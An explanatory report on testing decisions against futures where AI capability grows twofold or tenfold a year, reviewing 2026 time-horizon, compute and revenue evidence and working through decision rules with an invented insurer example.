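# Planning for Both Twofold and Tenfold Yearly Growth in AI Capability

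## What does it mean for AI capability to grow twofold or tenfold a year?

Planning for both twofold and tenfold yearly growth means testing a decision about artificial intelligence (AI) against two futures, one in which AI capability doubles each year and one in which it grows tenfold. A hospital group choosing a ten-year software contract, or a company ordering computer chips, works out what the decision would yield in each future and asks whether it could accept either result. The two rates are a planning convention and do not belong to any established, named method. They are round numbers, easy to compute with and far apart.

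The two growth rates are scenarios, which are described futures used to test a plan, with or without a probability attached. A forecast, by contrast, is a claim about what will happen, usually with a probability, and events can prove it wrong. An engineer who checks a bridge against a once-in-a-century flood is not predicting the flood, and a planner can likewise take the tenfold future seriously without expecting it. This report uses two rates because researchers still dispute how fast AI is improving, and most of their recent estimates on the best-known measure fall between two and ten times a year. It calls the two futures the 2x world and the 10x world, and it calls the measure on which a planner counts the growth the yardstick.

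### Doubling times and growth multiples

Researchers usually publish a doubling time, the time a quantity takes to double. Planners, who budget by the year, more often need the growth multiple, the factor by which the quantity rises in twelve months. If the doubling time is T months, a year holds 12/T doublings, so:

growth multiple = 2^(12/T)

A doubling time of 12 months gives 2^1, or 2x, growth a year. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, found that the length of task the best models could complete doubled about every 7 months between 2019 and 2025. That is 12/7, or 1.71, doublings a year, which gives 3.3x growth. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update of November 2026, puts the doubling time for the recent trend at about 3.6 months, which is 3.33 doublings, or 10x growth, a year. The doubling time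 in months equals 12 divided by the base-2 logarithm of the yearly multiple, so a quantity that grows fivefold a year doubles every 5.2 months.

Small changes in the doubling time, T, have large effects because halving T squares the yearly multiple. Shortening T from 7 months to 3.5 raises growth from 3.3x a year to nearly 11x.

### How far apart the two worlds drift

After n years, a quantity has grown by a factor of 2^n in the 2x world and 10^n in the 10x world, so the two worlds differ by a factor of 5^n. The difference is 5x after one year. After three years it is 125x, with growth of 8x in one world and 1,000x in the other.

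These growth rates are easier to picture as changes in time horizon. An AI system's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Kinniment and colleagues gave 27 hours as the longest time horizon for public models in November 2026. Starting from 27 hours, twofold and tenfold yearly growth would proceed as follows.

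| Years on | Growth, 2x world | Growth, 10x world | Gap (5^n) | Time horizon, 2x world | Time horizon, 10x world |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 10 | 5 | 54 hours | 270 hours |
| 2 | 4 | 100 | 25 | 108 hours | 2,700 hours |
| 3 | 8 | 1,000 | 125 | 216 hours | 27,000 hours |

If an AI system could complete 216-hour projects, a manager could give it work that would take one employee a little over five weeks at 40 hours a week. If it could complete 27,000-hour projects, the manager could give it work that would take one employee more than thirteen years at 2,000 hours a year, or about a third of a career, and would have to think quite differently about whom to hire.

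The gap can also be read as a delay, since capability grows about a thousandfold in three years in the 10x world and in ten years in the 2x world (2^10 is 1,024). A plan that fails in the 10x world in 2029 may therefore also fail in the 2x world around 2036, if it is still running.

### What a time horizon measures

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) proposed the time horizon because scores on standard tests gave little idea of what a model could do in practice. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR measures it. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt each task and uses the average time of those who succeed as the task's length. AI agents then attempt the same tasks, and METR fits an S-shaped curve relating each agent's chance of success to task length. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which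 the curve crosses 50%. The 80% horizon, taken from the same curve, is always shorter.

The time horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long the AI works on it; agents typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. It also averages very uneven results. GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on roughly a third of the tasks lasting between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and each has a clear goal that a program can score. The human times are for capable people new to the project, who take longer than those who know it well. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

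The choice of tasks alone can change a model's measured time horizon considerably. *WeirdML Time Horizons*, which used a different set of machine-learning problems, gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 38 hours. METR's estimate for the same model was about 12 hours, with an uncertainty interval of 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). Growth rates seem more robust than levels. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran METR's analysis to account for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

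Misjudging the starting level by a factor of 2.3 shifts a planner's dates by about four months if capability grows tenfold a year, and by about fourteen months if it grows twofold.

The 27,000-hour figure needs a heavier discount. METR counts only coherent tasks that nobody could split into independent pieces, so a thousand one-hour problems do not make a thousand-hour task. It is already hard to time people on very long tasks. When METR enlarged its task set, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and it estimated the rest. No one has timed a person on a single well-specified task lasting thirteen years, and it is unclear how many such tasks exist. The figure is useful as a sign of scale, but it does not describe a particular machine doing a particular job.

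### Why capability has no unit of its own

Time horizon is only one possible measure of capability, and others grow at very different rates. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that the underlying problem is that nobody has found a natural unit for capability. Lewis uses the distinction in measurement theory between interval and ratio scales. On an interval scale, such as degrees Celsius, each step is the same size. A ratio scale, such as kelvins, also has a true zero. Only a ratio scale gives meaning to "twice as much", so 2°C is not twice as hot as 1°C. Saying that AI has become ten times more capable requires a ratio scale of capability, which doesn't exist.

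Lewis's case is clearest with composite indices, which merge a model's scores on many tests into one number. The best known is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) from Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks AI trends. GPT-5 scored 2.7 on the index at first and 150 after Epoch changed the scale, so a percentage rise in the ECI has no meaning. The rise in points is more informative. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, reports that the best score has risen linearly by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models (which work through a problem before answering) appeared in September 2024.

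A straight line in ECI points can describe the same progress as a tenfold yearly rise in time horizon. Naam reports a rule of thumb in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that about five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. A gain of 14 points a year is then 2.8 doublings, or roughly 7x a year. On this conversion, the 2x world gains 5 points a year and the 10x world gains about 17.

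Treating hours of time horizon as the true unit of capability also leads to odd results. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of a little over 5 hours on METR's tasks, and its successor Opus 4.6, released less than three months later, had a horizon of about 12 hours. Lewis points out that if every hour counted equally, that single step would exceed all previous progress in AI.

Even one pair of measurements can yield several multiples. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's AI agents succeeded on an estimated 23% of research tasks of two to four hours in March 2026 and on 46% in October. The success rate doubled. The odds of success (successes divided by failures) almost tripled, from 0.30 to 0.85. The failure rate fell by only 30%, from 77% to 54%, and this matters most to a person who must check every output for mistakes. Because a success rate cannot pass 100%, it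 can double only once more, whether capability grows twofold or tenfold a year.

In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a shared measure of capability called perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of a text. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi welcomes the idea but objects that perplexity covers only the first stage of training and that scores from different model families are hard to compare. OpenAI's own figures illustrate the first objection. Perplexity differs little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, models almost three years apart, but the time horizon on the tasks in *WeirdML Time Horizons* rose by a factor of roughly 76 between them, from 24 minutes to about 31 hours.

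### The main yardsticks compared

Some measures avoid the problem of units because they count something physical or financial. Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, has grown 5x a year for the leading language models since 2020, according to Epoch AI. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown more slowly, at about 2.5x a year, and the performance that a dollar of AI chips buys has grown 1.49x a year. These all measure the inputs to AI rather than the capability that results.

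The price of a fixed level of performance changes much faster. Epoch AI measured how quickly the cost of matching an older model's test score fell over three years. The price of matching GPT-4's score on a set of doctoral-level science questions fell 40-fold a year. Across other tests and score levels, the rate ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold a year. The steepest falls were the most recent, so they may not last. The newest models, however, use far more computing per answer, and the cost of working at the frontier has risen.

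Revenue at the fastest-growing AI companies has recently grown as much as tenfold a year. Revenue is what customers pay, so it depends on sales efforts and competition as well as on the technology.

| Yardstick | What it counts | Recent yearly growth |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | Length of software task completed half the time | About 10x (Kinniment and colleagues); 5.7x on other tasks (*WeirdML Time Horizons*) |
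| Training compute | Operations used to train a leading language model | 5x (Epoch AI) |
| New chip capacity | Computing power of AI chips sold per quarter | 2.5x (Epoch AI) |
| Price of fixed performance | Cost of matching an older model's score | Falls 9-fold to 900-fold (Epoch AI) |
| Composite index (ECI) | Combined score on many tests | 14 points; no meaningful multiple (Epoch AI) |
| Revenue | Customers' spending | Up to about 10x at the fastest-growing companies |

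Going by the row for chip capacity, 2026 looks close to the 2x world, but going by the row for time horizon, it looks like the 10x world. The labels therefore mean something only once the planner names a measure. The right measure is whatever quantity the decision depends on, so the planner doesn't have to settle what capability really is. An electricity company sizing a grid connection needs to know how many chips its customers will install and how much power each one will draw. A firm that sells a service built on GPT-4-level answers needs to know the price of those answers, because its rivals can buy them too.

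An employer deciding which work to hand over to AI should use a time horizon measured on its own kind of work, at a success rate it can tolerate. This can greatly change the starting point. Naam, using internal company data, puts the 80% horizon on real research work at about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. After three years, 16 minutes becomes about two hours in the 2x world and 267 hours, or nearly seven working weeks, in the 10x world. The 10x figure is still 125 times the 2x figure, but an employer who had started from 27 hours would have made a very different staffing plan in both worlds.

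### Lead time

How much the choice of rate matters also depends on lead time, the delay between committing to something and being able to use it. Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt data centre takes about 2.1 years to build. In that time a yardstick grows about fourfold in the 2x world and about 126-fold in the 10x world, and the owner has to commit the money long before learning which world the data centre will open in. A customer who pays for an AI service month by month is in a far easier position, because after one month the yardstick is only 14% higher in the 10x world than in the 2x world.

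## Which of the two rates does the evidence of 2026 support?

The evidence of 2026 supports a growth rate much closer to tenfold than twofold a year on software tasks that a computer can mark right or wrong. Growth looks slower on work that calls for judgement or high reliability, and researchers disagree about how long the fast pace can last.

### METR's trend, 2019 to 2026

In January 2026, METR rechecked the seven-month doubling time it had published in March 2025. It used 228 tasks instead of 170, including more than twice as many long ones. The estimated doubling time since 2019 stayed the same, but the estimate for recent years became much shorter.

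| Models counted | Doubling time, old tasks | Yearly growth | Doubling time, new tasks | Yearly growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6x | 197 days | 3.6x |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 4.6x | 131 days | 6.9x |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 10x | 89 days | 17x |

(METR rounds 196 days to seven months, which gives the slightly lower multiple of 3.3x.)

A planner could get almost any yearly multiple between 4x and 17x from this table by choosing a starting date. A later start describes the current pace better but leaves fewer models to fit a line through. Even for models since 2023, METR's interval for the doubling time on the new tasks runs from 107 to 161 days, or 10.7x to 4.8x a year. The choice of tasks also affects the rate. On the new set, METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57% while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, which made the line between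 them steeper. METR thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

In February 2026 one forecaster read these figures as growth of "10x a year" and expected it to slow in 2026 or 2027. AI companies had been expanding reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives a reward when it succeeds. Because this stage started as a small share of their computing power, they could scale it up much faster than their total. The forecaster argued that this would stop once the share was large, and that the doubling time would then drift back towards seven months. That had not happened by November 2026, when Kinniment and colleagues reported a doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days. This is still tenfold growth a year, though the predicted slowdown could yet come in 2027.

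Comparing the published horizons of individual models gives a lower figure. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, had a horizon of 5.3 hours on METR's tasks. A year later, the longest horizon among public models was 27 hours, a fivefold rise. Tenfold growth would have produced a horizon of 53 hours. METR's interval for Opus 4.5 runs from 170 to 729 minutes, so with that uncertainty alone, the rise could be anywhere from 2.2-fold to 9.5-fold. METR also changed its tasks between the two measurements. A trend fitted across many models is a better guide than this ratio, but the ratio by itself does not confirm the 10x figure.

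A single measurement can mislead in the other direction too. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* describes a guess made in January 2026 that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80th percentile of about 40 hours. A few weeks later Claude Opus 4.6 was measured at about 12 hours, half the guess, and the forecaster concluded that the guess had been too low. METR's figure in November was 27 hours, close to the original guess.

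### Checks on the measure

Several researchers have tested whether the trend comes from METR's statistics rather than the models. In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, the doubling time changed by less than 10%. This is reassuring for anyone using the 10x rate, because a 10% change either way from 3.6 months still gives yearly growth of about 8x to 13x. ErnestScribbler could not test one possible bias because METR had not published the necessary data. If METR tended to give its harder tasks to stronger people, they would have finished sooner than typical professionals, making the recorded lengths of those tasks too short. Horizons measured in typical professionals' working hours would then have grown even faster than METR estimated.

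METR also found a mistake in its own curve-fitting, which until March 2026 included a penalty term that pulled the estimates away from the best fit to the data (*Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, 2026).

A deeper problem is that equal multiples may not represent equal progress. METR's method assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped that assumption. They used METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models to fit a flexible curve relating human time to difficulty for AI. The curve predicted success on families of tasks left out of the fit better than an improved version of METR's method did, by all twelve of their measures of accuracy.

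The curve is nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes, so tasks across this range are about equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold rises. The leading models crossed the flat stretch around 2024, between GPT-4o at about 6 minutes and Claude 3.7 Sonnet at about an hour. Nguyen and Fithian's results mostly rule out the possibility that this crossing made the recent trend look steeper than it was. When they estimated each model's ability directly from its successes and failures, without converting to hours, the rescaled scores almost coincided with METR's horizons. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that growth has been exponential.

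Their finding matters more for the future, because the 228 tasks they analysed extend only to about 30 hours, and longer tasks may not get harder at the same steady rate. Going from 27 hours to 270, which takes one year in the 10x world, could be much harder or much easier than going from 2.7 to 27.

Good fits to past data do not settle the matter either. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* compares four statistical models of how AI ability has grown over time. All four fit METR's time-horizon results up to early 2026 about equally well, but their forecasts differ widely, so those results alone cannot show which model is right.

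### Work that a computer cannot mark

METR's November update added longer and more open-ended tasks. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's own researchers found none of the designs useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). A likely explanation is that reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the answer at once, as in coding and mathematics, and is hard to apply where success is vague or takes months to show, as in choosing a research direction.

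Epoch AI, in *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, found that progress had sped up on three measures, most of them focused on programming and mathematics. Progress had not clearly sped up on WeirdML V2, a set of machine-learning problems that models attempt without outside tools, although Epoch AI had only about a year of earlier data for comparison. Epoch AI warns that the acceleration may not extend to work that is hard to check.

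Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that METR's chart is almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. Witkin relies partly on METR's own list of ways its tasks differ from real jobs: a program scores every task, no other agents are involved, resources are seldom tight, and mistakes seldom have serious consequences. Witkin also objects that METR timed a small and unrepresentative group of people. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, accepts the chart for the sake of argument but considers 50% success a low bar. He adds that Claude Mythos, which has a 16-hour horizon and caused alarm in the spring of 2026, was not far above the existing trend on Epoch AI's broader index.

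These are good reasons not to assume that a 27-hour horizon applies in a law firm or a hospital. They are weaker as evidence about growth, because performance on an unrealistic test can still improve at the same rate as performance on real work. Outside software, the signs about whether it does are discouraging. Nguyen and Fithian cite two earlier studies, one of video understanding and one of a wide range of economically useful tasks, in which the time a person needed for a task was a poor predictor of whether AI would succeed at it. Where that is true, the time horizon is the wrong measure to use, however fast it grows.

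### Task records from OpenAI and Google

AI companies have begun to publish data on how well agents do the work of the companies' own employees, which is messier than METR's tasks. In September 2026 OpenAI reported on tasks its researchers gave to coding agents between January and July. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge the outcomes, grouped the tasks by how long a person would have needed to do them, and left out those with an uncertain result. Success rates generally rose in every group. But a person had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours.

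OpenAI's November update gives success rates for agents working on their own. Between March and October, the rate doubled from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours and rose from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Results varied greatly with the kind of work. Agents succeeded in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing the software that serves finished models to users. TechRadar reported in *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* that the rate from August to October was 69% for communication tasks and 43% for building research infrastructure.

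Fitting the kind of curve METR uses to OpenAI's four success rates gives a rough estimate of growth. The midpoints of the two groups, on a logarithmic scale, are about 2.8 and 5.7 hours. The curve through the March figures crosses 50% at about 50 minutes, and the curve through the October figures crosses it at a little over two hours. The 50% horizon therefore grew 2.6-fold in seven months, or about 5x a year. On the same curves, the 80% horizon rose from about 13 minutes to 16, which is only 1.6x a year.

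The two answers differ so much because the October curve is flatter. Agents improved most on long tasks that they used to fail, and the curve implies that they improved much less on short ones. The 80% figure should be read with caution because it is extrapolated from tasks of several hours down to tasks of a few minutes. METR (2026) describes the same weakness in its own method. Its curve has only two parameters, so better results on hard tasks can lower the estimated 80% horizon.

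But fuller data seem to support the slower rate. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend suggests. Naam also estimates that METR-style horizons for the latest models are 33 times as long as the horizon in OpenAI's records and 41 times as long as the one in Google's. METR had expected some gap, perhaps as much as tenfold, because it times people who are new to a project. Google DeepMind has published figures for only one period, so its records don't show a growth rate.

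Closing a 33-fold gap in level takes about five doublings, which is 18 months at METR's recent pace and five years in the 2x world. Naam's claim about growth therefore matters more to a planner than the size of the gap, but it is less certain. OpenAI reports that its researchers have been giving agents longer and higher-level work as the agents improve. Grouping tasks by length corrects for only part of that shift. If the tasks within each group also became harder, the success rates would understate how much the agents had improved. Nobody outside the company can tell how large this effect is.

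### Growth tied to computing power

Even a correct measurement of recent growth leaves open whether it can continue. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, set out the most developed argument that it may not. Their model begins with two assumptions. First, a model's time horizon depends on its training compute, C, multiplied by a factor, A, for the quality of the algorithms:

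time horizon = F(A × C)

Second, algorithms improve through experiments, which also use compute. If E is the compute spent on experiments, then:

rate of improvement in A ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

The exponent λ sets how much extra experiments help, and β allows for good ideas becoming harder to find. After a while the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times the growth rate of E. Both parts of progress then depend on compute. If companies keep dividing their compute between training and experiments in the same proportions, and if horizons and compute have both grown steadily, as they did between 2019 and 2025, the result is:

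growth rate of time horizon = c × growth rate of research compute

Here c is a constant that Whitfill and colleagues estimate from OpenAI's history. The growth rates are logarithmic, which is equivalent to counting doublings per year. If compute growth halves, horizons double half as often, so yearly growth of 10x would fall to 3.2x, not 5x.

The researchers tested part of the theory by comparing models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, where the algorithms stayed roughly the same while training compute varied. A single slope accounted for about 91% of the variation in time horizon within the families, and about 95% after correcting for how efficiently the developers had used their compute. The researchers call the evidence limited because it covers only two families and the line levels off somewhat at the top.

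If spending follows OpenAI's own projections, in which growth slows from about 2028, the forecast date for a one-month horizon at 50% success moves from 2029 to 2033. At 80% success, the date is seven years later than a simple extension of the trend suggests. The delay is longer for higher reliability because those milestones come later anyway, so more of the progress toward them happens after the slowdown.

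The second assumption is the weak point. Whitfill and colleagues assume that only experiments limit progress in algorithms, so adding researchers, human or artificial, makes no difference. They acknowledge that this rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems improve AI software faster and faster without more chips. If AI is already speeding up research substantially, their forecast will be too slow.

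### METR's study of Anthropic

There is now some evidence that AI progress has accelerated. Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, METR examined Anthropic's internal data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 of its staff. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes the main findings. Scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It attributed most of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in research. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives the share as about 80%, a figure METR considers very uncertain.

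METR listed several reasons for caution. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement in real work. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast. Staff estimated in informal polls that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast, but METR gave these answers little weight. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers have to take much on trust.

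The Anthropic study is good evidence that progress at one company sped up, but it does not independently confirm the 10x rate. Progress at 1.9 times the old pace means 1.9 times as many doublings a year, so a measure that had been growing 3.3x a year would grow 9.7x. Those rates roughly match METR's old and new trends, but the dates do not fit. On METR's tasks the trend had already steepened by 2024, well before October 2025. If horizons were growing tenfold a year by then, 1.9 times that pace would be nearly 80x a year, and public models have shown nothing of the kind.

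The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano explain the speed-up differently. According to Naam, their analysis suggests that faster growth in spending and other inputs accounts for much of it, and how much is due to AI remains an open question. Naam adds that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals. This doesn't directly contradict METR's firmest claim, which is about training compute, because a company can keep increasing its training compute at the same rate while spending much more on experiments, staff and running its own agents.

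The cause of growth matters to a planner because it affects how growth responds when money is tighter. Growth that comes from spending slows when spending does, much as Whitfill and colleagues predict, but growth that comes from AI doing research could continue with less new investment and might speed up further. METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would halt progress in the next 12 months, but it had little confidence in that conclusion, and its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the study.

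### Why both worlds stay in the plan

The measures growing at close to 10x a year are the 50% time horizon on checkable software tasks and, more recently, revenue. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration*, calculates that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2x in 2024, 4.7x in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8x in early 2026. Much of this acceleration came from Anthropic's increasing share of the total, since Anthropic had been growing 10x a year and OpenAI 3x to 4x. The combined growth rate will stay near 10x only if Anthropic can keep up its pace as a much larger company.

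Training compute, at 5x a year, falls near the middle of the range, and so does the 50% horizon in OpenAI's records. The computing power of new chips, at 2.5x, is closer to the 2x world. The 80% horizon on OpenAI's own research work is below 2x, at roughly 1.6x, though that estimate is the least reliable of the set. An employer who wants to leave agents unsupervised on ordinary, messy work should therefore take seriously the possibility that the 2x world describes the present.

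For checkable software work, returning to twofold yearly growth would take a severe slowdown. Suppose time horizons grow tenfold a year while compute grows fivefold, and the rule of Whitfill and colleagues holds. Compute growth would then have to fall to about 1.6x a year for horizon growth to fall to 2x. If the leading companies' compute grew only as fast as the supply of new chips, at 2.5x a year, horizons would still grow 3.7x. Horizon growth could fall to 2x if AI investment collapsed or if a run of longer tasks proved unusually hard for AI.

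Tenfold yearly growth is just as hard to rule out. The slowdown that some expected in 2026 did not arrive, and if METR is right about Anthropic, the companies now have a source of progress that did not exist when the seven-month trend was set. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi considers much faster progress in 2027 a realistic possibility. He rejects any plan that needs more time than that would leave, and any plan that fails if the decisive events come after 2027.

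## How is a decision tested in both worlds?

The test looks for a robust decision, one whose results are acceptable in both worlds even if it is best in neither. A single sheet of paper is enough for a first attempt. The steps are:

1. Name the decision, the date by which it has to pay off, and the yardstick it depends on.
2. Describe each world at that date.
3. List the options, including at least one that the planner can change later.
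4. Estimate what each option yields in each world.
5. Compare the options.
6. Look for conditions in which the preferred option fails.
7. Redesign the option to survive those conditions, and compare again.

### An invented example

The company in this example and all its figures are fictional. An insurer has to replace the software its staff use to handle claims because the supplier will soon stop supporting it. The new system has to last from the end of 2026 to the end of 2029, and its value depends mainly on how much of the work AI agents can do alone. The insurer therefore measures AI capability by the 80% time horizon on its own claims, which is now 30 minutes.

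By the end of 2029, that horizon would reach 4 hours in the 2x world and 500 hours in the 10x world. An agent with a 4-hour horizon could usually handle a routine claim from start to finish, while one with a 500-hour horizon could usually handle a disputed claim that would take one employee about three months.

For each world, the insurer has to write down its assumptions about regulation and adoption as well as the time horizon, since a 500-hour horizon would save it little if the law required an employee to approve every payment. In one of the two AI scenarios that the technology publisher O'Reilly uses for planning, even very capable AI takes decades to spread because integration is costly and regulation slows adoption. The insurer assumes that regulators let agents settle claims in both worlds, and that its rivals adopt agents as soon as they work.

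The insurer considers three options. Option A is a system tuned to today's models, which is cheap to install but hard to change. Option B is a full rebuild of the claims department around future agents. Option C is a modular system whose parts the insurer can replace one at a time, with AI suppliers on short contracts. The table shows each option's estimated net result over the three years, in millions of dollars, and its regret, which is how much less it yields in a given world than the best available option in that world.

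| Option | Result, 2x world | Result, 10x world | Regret, 2x world | Regret, 10x world | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: tuned to today's models | 10 | −4 | 0 | 34 | 34 |
| B: full rebuild | −8 | 30 | 18 | 0 | 18 |
| C: modular, short contracts | 7 | 20 | 3 | 10 | 10 |

A loses money in the 10x world because rivals with better agents undercut the insurer before the system pays for itself. B loses money in the 2x world because the agents it was designed for are not available in time. C costs more to build than A and benefits less from the new agents than B.

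### Four ways to compare the options

The expected value of an option is the average of its results, weighted by their probabilities. If p is the probability of the 10x world and 1 − p the probability of the 2x world, then:

A = 10(1 − p) − 4p = 10 − 14p

B = −8(1 − p) + 30p = −8 + 38p

C = 7(1 − p) + 20p = 7 + 13p

Two options have equal expected value at their break-even probability. It depends only on how far each option leads the other in the world that suits it:

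break-even p = lead in the 2x world ÷ (lead in the 2x world + lead in the 10x world)

A leads C by 3 in the 2x world, and C leads A by 24 in the 10x world, so the two have equal expected value when p, the chance of the 10x world, is 3/27, or 0.11. C leads B by 15 in the 2x world and trails it by 10 in the 10x world, so those two are equal when p is 15/25, or 0.60. C has the highest expected value when p is between 0.11 and 0.60. A director who puts the chance of the 10x world at 20% and another who puts it at 50% disagree strongly about AI, but both should choose C. It is much easier to agree that p lies in that range than to agree on a figure, because the measurements of 2026 are so far apart.

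The other three rules don't use p. The worst-case rule, which the mathematician Abraham Wald proposed, ranks options by their worst result. *The Mighty Maximin and worst-case analysis* explains that Wald adapted it from game theory by treating nature as a hostile opponent. The worst results are −4 for A, −8 for B and 7 for C, so the insurer would choose C.

Under minimax regret, which the statistician Leonard Savage proposed in 1951, planners choose the option whose largest regret is smallest. This is again C, with a largest regret of 10. Planners also call the rule "least worst regret". *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (Anderson and Zachary, 2022) reports proposals to use it in waste management, flood defence and choosing sites for facilities.

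Under the acceptable-threshold rule, the planner sets a minimum in advance and accepts any option that meets it in every world. Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso (2011), in *What Makes A Good Decision?*, defend a version called robust satisficing, in which the planner decides what outcome would be good enough and then looks for the option that delivers it under the widest set of circumstances. If the insurer's minimum is to avoid a loss, only C qualifies.

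When all four rules agree, the insurer doesn't have to decide which of them is right. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) reports similar agreement in a pilot study, which rated 13 government capabilities against a set of AI emergency scenarios and ranked them under several decision rules. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries came near the top under almost every rule. The exception was a rule that counted a capability only where it would decide the outcome. Mobilising institutions met that condition in 4% of scenarios, and containing an AI system already in use met it in 32%. The ranking is provisional because the researchers covered only a fifth of their list, with at most two ratings for each capability.

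### Looking for what breaks the preferred option

The insurer now looks for conditions that would make C fail. C's results depend on the cost of making the parts interchangeable and on what suppliers charge customers with short contracts. If the building work costs $4 million more than planned, C yields 3 in the 2x world and 16 in the 10x world. It still has the highest expected value for p between 0.26 and 0.44.

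Suppose instead that the building work goes to plan, but that in the 10x world demand for AI exceeds supply and suppliers charge short-contract customers $8 million more. C then yields (7, 12) and is the best option when p is between 0.16 and 0.45.

If both problems occur, C yields (3, 8) and never has the highest expected value, whatever the value of p. It comes closest when p is about 0.35, where A and B each have an expected value of $5.2 million and C has one of $4.7 million. C's largest regret rises to 22, so B now has the smallest maximum regret, at 18. C still has the best worst case, a profit of $3 million.

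| Rule | Choice when C yields (7, 20) | Choice when C yields (3, 8) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | A if p is below 0.11, C up to 0.60, B above that | A if p is below 0.35, B above that |
| Worst case | C | C |
| Minimax regret | C | B |
| Threshold of no loss | C | C |

### Why the rules part

C never has the highest expected value, because a mixture of A and B would beat it in both worlds. If the insurer could handle 63% of its claims through A and 37% through B, with results in proportion, it would make about $3.3 million in the 2x world and $8.6 million in the 10x world. The mixture's expected value is higher than C's at every p, and it is a weighted average of A's and B's, so for any p, at least one of A and B must also beat C.

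An insurer with several regional offices might be able to divide its work this way, and if so it should drop C. If it has to choose one system for the whole company, C is the only option that makes money in both worlds. Anderson and Zachary give a similar example, with three options and three scenarios, in which the worst-case rule and minimax regret both select an option that would not be best under any set of probabilities. Their example shows that using such rules is not the same as treating all scenarios as equally likely, contrary to a common belief.

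C can again win on expected value if the insurer counts losses more heavily than gains. If each dollar lost counts as two, A scores (10, −8), B scores (−16, 30), and C stays at (3, 8), so C is best for p between 0.30 and 0.46. Much of the difference between expected value and the worst-case rule therefore comes from how much a loss matters. Anderson and Zachary show that a decision-maker who maximises expected value after weighting results in this way ends up making the worst-case choice as they become more and more averse to risk.

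The worst-case rule and minimax regret can also disagree because the worst-case rule depends on the level of each result, while minimax regret depends only on differences between options in the same world. Suppose that, with the original figures, in which C yields (7, 20), the 10x world also brings a price war that costs the insurer $50 million whichever system it has. The results become (10, −54) for A, (−8, −20) for B and (7, −30) for C. The worst-case choice switches from C to B, but the regrets and break-even probabilities don't change because the price war leaves the difference between any two options the same.

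Anderson and Zachary consider this a good reason to prefer regret in infrastructure planning, where some scenarios bring large, hard-to-estimate costs that the planner's choice cannot affect. But the size of the loss itself can matter a great deal. An insurer with reserves of $25 million would survive the price war with B and go bankrupt with C, and the regret figures don't show this.

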